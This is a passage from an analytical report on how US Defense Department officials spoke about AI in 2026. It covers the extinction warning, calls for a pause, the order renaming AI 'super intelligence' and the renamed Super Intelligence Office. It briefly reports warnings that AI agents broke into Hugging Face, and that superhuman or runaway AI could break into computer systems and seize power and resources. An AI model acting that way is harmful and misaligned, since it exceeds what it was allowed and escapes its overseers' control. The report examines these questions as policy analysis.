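MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI backed calls to slow AI development, and Népszava reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did too. Their organisations make Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, so the makers of every chatbot on GenAI.mil now favoured slowing the technology that the department had promised to keep up with.

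### Michael on the extinction warning

Emil Michael answered Coxon on 10 September at a defense industry conference in Washington. *五角大楼高官驳斥Anthropic研究员“AI消灭人类”*, an article by 杨 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes both sides of the exchange. In posts viewed more than 150 million times, Coxon had written that people inside the industry believed AI could kill everyone before the end of the decade. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives by racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He expected that superhuman systems would soon be able to break into any computer system, overturn any field overnight, and gain real power and resources.

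Michael said it was easy to get caught in a doom loop about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity. He thought Coxon had put everybody's fears, of data centres and of change in general, into one well-written tweet. He believed free markets, cooperation within the industry and contact with the government could reduce the harms. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that some AI researchers disagreed with him and backed the warning.

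Michael's reply was mostly about why people are afraid. In the remarks that 杨 reports, he didn't say whether AI systems would soon be able to do what Coxon described, but his remedies hint at what he expects. Markets can deal with harms that people notice and survive, because a company that sells a bad chatbot loses customers and fixes it. Coxon was worried about a system that nobody would get a second chance to fix. Michael's answer makes most sense if he doesn't expect such a system, or doesn't expect it soon.

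According to Népszava, Trump believes that people will keep control of AI and considers the fears unfounded. He could believe this and still expect AI to become enormously powerful.

Earlier in the year, on 4 June, Michael had said at a Washington Post event that he was concerned about the "cyber weapons" that AI companies were releasing, such as Anthropic's Mythos, according to Military Times' *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026). Two days before the event, the White House had released an executive order that set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". Through it, companies can volunteer to have the department scan their systems for software vulnerabilities before release. Michael suggested that companies with dangerous models give the government 30 days to examine them, which might allow it to find weaknesses in electricity grids or public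 hospitals before attackers did. He said OpenAI, Google and even Anthropic had agreed this was a good idea.

Hegseth's model parity rule requires the department to be able to deploy a new model within 30 days after its release, while Michael was asking for 30 days before release to examine it. This is one of the few times a leader of the push has treated a new model as something to examine first, and it is better evidence of preparation than most of the January strategy. But he described examining what attackers might do with a model, and didn't mention checking whether the model would do what its operators wanted.

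At the same event, Michael said he would be "shocked" if three quarters of the department weren't using AI in some way by the end of 2026. That would be about 2.25 million people, compared with the 1.7 million who had used GenAI.mil by late September, according to his deputy's figures. The closest he has come to such a specific forecast about AI's capabilities is his expectation that the next few models will transform war. He gave the timing in model releases rather than years, and he didn't specify what the models would have to do. Transforming war wouldn't necessarily require much intelligence, since cheap drones that aren't very intelligent have already transformed the war in Ukraine.

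### Stanley and Meink on slowing down

Cameron Stanley, the AI chief, spoke at a Punchbowl News event on 23 September, hours before Chinese President Xi Jinping was due in the United States. MeriTalk reports that he described AI as "accelerating quite rapidly" and said the American technology sector was ahead and would stay ahead. He acknowledged risks "with any technology that you're integrating", but called "unilateral disarmament" the wrong approach.

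Stanley may have used "accelerating" to mean that models are improving at an increasing rate, which is a claim about capability, or only that the field is moving fast. He mentioned a pilot programme to speed up defense contracting, and work on intelligence, logistics and warfighting, but these examples don't show which he meant. He also called GenAI.mil part of an "awakening" to data-driven decisions, an approach that managers praised long before chatbots existed.

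Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said that winning the race and staying ahead was probably among the most important things the United States had to do, militarily and economically, and that the country must not lose, according to Népszava.

The officials' claims about AI itself are easier to assess apart from their views on policy.

| Speaker, 2026 | On AI today | On AI in future | On policy |
|---|---|---|---|
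| Michael, 4 June | Some models are "cyber weapons" | Three quarters of the department will be using AI by the end of the year | Companies could give the government 30 days to examine dangerous models |
| Michael, 10 September | Nothing reported | Predictions of extinction and mass unemployment are a doom loop | Markets, industry cooperation and contact with the government can reduce harms |
| Meink, September | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | The country must win the race and stay ahead |
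| Stanley, 23 September | AI is accelerating, and American companies lead | American companies will stay ahead | The country shouldn't slow down alone |

Stanley's only prediction is about how countries rank in AI, and a country can stay ahead even if the field is progressing very slowly. None of these remarks, as reported, includes a date or a probability for AGI or superintelligence.

Stanley's objection to slowing down doesn't fit the tool reading very well. On that reading, the department's main problems are its data, its procedures and its shortage of trained staff, and it already has years of work to do with the models it has. If the AI companies stopped improving their models for a year, the department would have time to catch up. An official who only wanted to keep pace with the companies wouldn't have much reason to object either, since a pause would make that easier. Stanley would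 have the strongest reason to object if he thought the models of the next few years would matter a great deal and China might get equivalent ones first.

There are more ordinary explanations. Trump had called opposition to AI a "SICK conspiracy" and argued that American restrictions would benefit China. A serving official was unlikely to contradict him just before a summit with Xi. Even someone who thought AI gave only a slight edge in logistics wouldn't want to give that edge to China.

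On the day Stanley spoke, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until safeguards are in place. Stanley's objection to a "unilateral" pause applies to that bill, since Congress can't bind Chinese companies. It doesn't apply to a pause that China joins, and Sanders had also called on Trump and Xi to negotiate a pause and a ban on superintelligence. Stanley's reported remarks don't cover such an agreement. An official who expected superintelligence and feared losing control of it could oppose the bill and support the agreement.

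According to Népszava, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, warned that a runaway AI that breaks into websites and damages systems is as much a danger to the Pentagon as to any other organisation. This danger exists with or without China. He thought the department could be very good at assessing such risks but had so far avoided the responsibility. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a company that supplies GenAI.mil, and the department is encouraging its own staff to build thousands of agents. Stanley is right that every technology has risks, but that doesn't address Blumenthal's warning.

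### The executive order

Trump started promoting a new name for AI on 22 September, the day before Stanley's remarks. He told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake" and proposed "super intelligence" instead, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. He made the name official a week later in Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026).

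Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the text of the order. Trump opens by writing that today's frontier systems far exceed what people envisioned when the term "artificial intelligence" was first used, and that as they improve they "increasingly represent" a new era. He mentions "transformative capabilities" and "limitless opportunities", but doesn't say how much progress he expects or by when.

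The order gives "super intelligence" the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" has in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code, the broad definition Trump also used in his January 2025 order on AI dominance. By 30 September, the term therefore covered anything that already counted as AI, including a spam filter.

Agencies have to use the new term in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. They don't have to replace the old term in laws or in existing regulations, presidential actions, contracts and grants. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's briefing, points out that the order has no penalties and places no obligations on private companies. Trump nevertheless posted on 8 October that the White House considered anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY".

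The order's instruction to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, could matter later. He was given 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition that reflects the capabilities Trump describes at the start of the order. This is difficult to do well. A definition that deserved the word "super", such as AI that beats the best humans in nearly every field, would suggest that somebody in the government had thought about what superintelligence is, but it would exclude the department's chatbots and targeting software. If the definition stayed as broad as it is now, the term would still mean nothing more than AI. Arnold & Porter notes that only Congress can change the statutory definition, and that a broader or narrower one could change which products fall under existing laws.

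Trump's stated reasons for the change are about how the technology sounds. "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial," he said on the morning of the signing, according to MeriTalk. Hindustan Times describes the aim as improving public opinion of AI, and cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 71 percent preferred stricter guardrails and 73 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community. The subheading of *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026), Defense One's explanation of the term, describes Trump as rebranding AI "with an existing term of art".

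On the same day, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a White House accord on frontier models, in which the companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls and audits. The accord is better evidence of concern about stronger AI than the order is, because it covers what companies should do with their most capable models, but it doesn't give the department a task.

### What the Navy and the Marine Corps told their people

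The services passed on the order in October. *A 'super' rebrand* (Simkins, 2026) reports that the Navy's memo applies to all its commands and personnel, and covers operations orders, wargame documents and reports to Congress as well as ordinary correspondence. Senior commanders had 30 days to check their websites, public releases and presentations for the old term and report that they had finished.

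The memo contradicts itself. According to *U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications*, the director of the Navy staff states that modern systems now "surpass traditional definitions" of automation and artificial intelligence, but he defines "super intelligence" by quoting the legal definition of artificial intelligence. If the systems had surpassed that definition, it couldn't cover them. He also wants new doctrine on autonomous and decision-support systems to reflect "Super Intelligence" governance, which under his definition means governance of the same systems as before.

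In a message of 23 October, the Marine Corps told Marines to use the new term in official writing. Under its guidance, the term covers the same technologies as the statutory definition of AI, and the rules on security, privacy, acquisition and responsible use stay the same, according to Military.com's account, which The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* summarises. Leaving the rules on responsible use unchanged suggests that the Marine Corps did not think the systems themselves were about to change.

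The Vanguard USA also reports that the Navy has asked for "Super Intelligence" concepts for laying out the systems inside its SSN(X) attack submarine. This is a hard design problem, and software that the Navy would have called AI a year earlier may well help with it.

### From CDAO to Super Intelligence Office

On 13 November the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. The office got a logo, new social media accounts and a new web address, SI.mil. Stanley called the change "a clear signal of where the Department of War is going", according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). He said the office had moved beyond experimental prototypes and would "harness the full power of sovereign Super Intelligence" to achieve decisive military superiority.

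According to the same announcement, existing programmes, requests for proposals and partnerships will continue uninterrupted, although someone who read only Stanley's quotation might conclude that the department was now planning for superintelligence. The phrase "decisive military superiority" is close to what Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks expect superintelligence to provide. The office still supports the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform, and still has to get tools to troops "at speed and scale". Its mission is to enable an "SI-First" military. Hegseth's term in January was "AI-first", which he defined in terms of redesigning procedures around "current AI technology".

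Stanley doesn't explain "sovereign", which in discussions of AI usually means that a country controls its own models, data and computers. The department mostly buys access to models from companies, so he may have meant the national computing centres in the AI Arsenal request, where the department could train large models on classified data. If so, he was referring to a plan he had already described to Congress in May.

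The new name also went slightly further than the order required. A literal replacement would have produced the "Chief Digital and Super Intelligence Office". The department dropped "digital" too, although the office still runs the main data platform. This suggests that the department liked the new brand, or perhaps only wanted a shorter name.

Foreign readers may take the name literally. UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*, a Ukrainian summary of a Breaking Defense report, mostly writes "superintelligence" as one word and quotes Stanley on "sovereign superintelligence". It also explains that the term normally refers to a hypothetical AI that surpasses people, and that no such system exists, but a hurried analyst in Beijing might leave that out. Karl Mueller's point that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI applies here, because the department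 has given its main AI office the name researchers use for the technology a rival would most fear.

### What left the office's website

The renaming made the office harder to study. In September, its website listed separate deputies for warfighting, intelligence, enterprise work and strategy. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by late November the leadership page listed only Stanley and his principal deputy, Andrew Mapes. Basic details about the office's current priorities and structure were also gone, and spokespersons gave no updated information about either.

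They also declined to confirm who was running Maven, the software that helps commanders choose targets. An anonymous source told Vincent that Colonel Molly Solsbury was no longer the programme's director, and suggested that several other senior posts were empty. The department had announced her appointment only in August.

People outside the office mostly wanted to know who was accountable. Savan Kong, the department's former chief experience officer, said that reorganising was normal but that who runs a programme like Maven "isn't a minor detail". He and others thought companies, Congress and the troops who depend on the software needed to know. A former military official warned that without transparency people might misuse AI, with consequences for security at home and abroad. The false nuclear report and the reported over-reliance on Maven before the school strike make these concerns practical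 even if the models never improve.

The missing pages also make it harder to tell what the department expects from AI. Outsiders might not find out if Stanley appointed a deputy for frontier models or AGI, and they couldn't easily confirm that the office had never appointed one. The department may have good security reasons for hiding the names of people involved in targeting, but it could still publish their job titles.

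### Whether the label shows a changed expectation

Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. The department's use of the term does not show that the department itself expects AI to reach that level, because it was following an order that applied to the whole executive branch. Civilian agencies such as the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation changed their wording too.

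The renaming is almost no evidence of what the department believes about superintelligence, because its leaders would have adopted the president's new term whether or not they expected superintelligence within ten years. An observer who gave even odds before September that they expected it should still give about even odds.

Nobody in the department acts as though superintelligence has already arrived, which is what the term "super intelligence" would imply if the government meant it literally. An office that believed it had superintelligence on its networks wouldn't need an $821 million contract to help connect its databases. The literal reading is also a bolder claim than Coxon's, since he said only that superhuman systems were coming soon.

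"SI-First" makes no prediction that anyone could check later. Forecasters who use "superintelligence" in its research sense usually make more specific claims, which can be checked. Coxon's warning had a deadline, the end of the decade. Népszava mentions a former Anthropic employee who put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at 10 percent. Miles Brundage forecast what AI would be able to do in computer work by 2027. These people may be badly wrong, and they are among the more worried voices in the field, so they don't represent expert opinion as a whole.

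The label fits the suspicion that part of the push is for show, though the showmanship here is Trump's. An official who wanted to warn colleagues about superintelligence in 2027 would now need another word for it, because "we will have super intelligence on every network by 2028" now means only that every network will have some AI. Searching for the term in documents written after September 2026 is therefore not a useful way to find out what the department expects.

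### Michael's seat on the Super Intelligence Force

In the autumn Trump also formed a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. ExecutiveGov reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and that its members include Michael, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Given its members' jobs, the force could deal with matters ranging from Chinese AI projects to fraud and hiring.

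The force has 120 days to report on AI risks. Because Trump created the force after signing the September order, its report isn't due before late January 2027, around when Feinberg's report to Congress on the AI futures committee's work is due. Michael is a vice chair of one body and, by law, a member of the other. He could therefore connect the two and bring what they learn about stronger AI back to the offices he controls, but he would first have to treat the subject as more than a doom loop.

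So far the appointment seems to have given Michael a role without giving the department a new duty. When the department renamed the CDAO in November, it announced no new work on forecasting, controlling or testing stronger AI. The scans of new models through the June clearinghouse are the closest thing to such a duty, but they predate the force, and companies can decline to take part. A new duty would look more like an order for one of Michael's six organisations to test every frontier model for specified abilities before the department deploys it, with the authority to delay its use.
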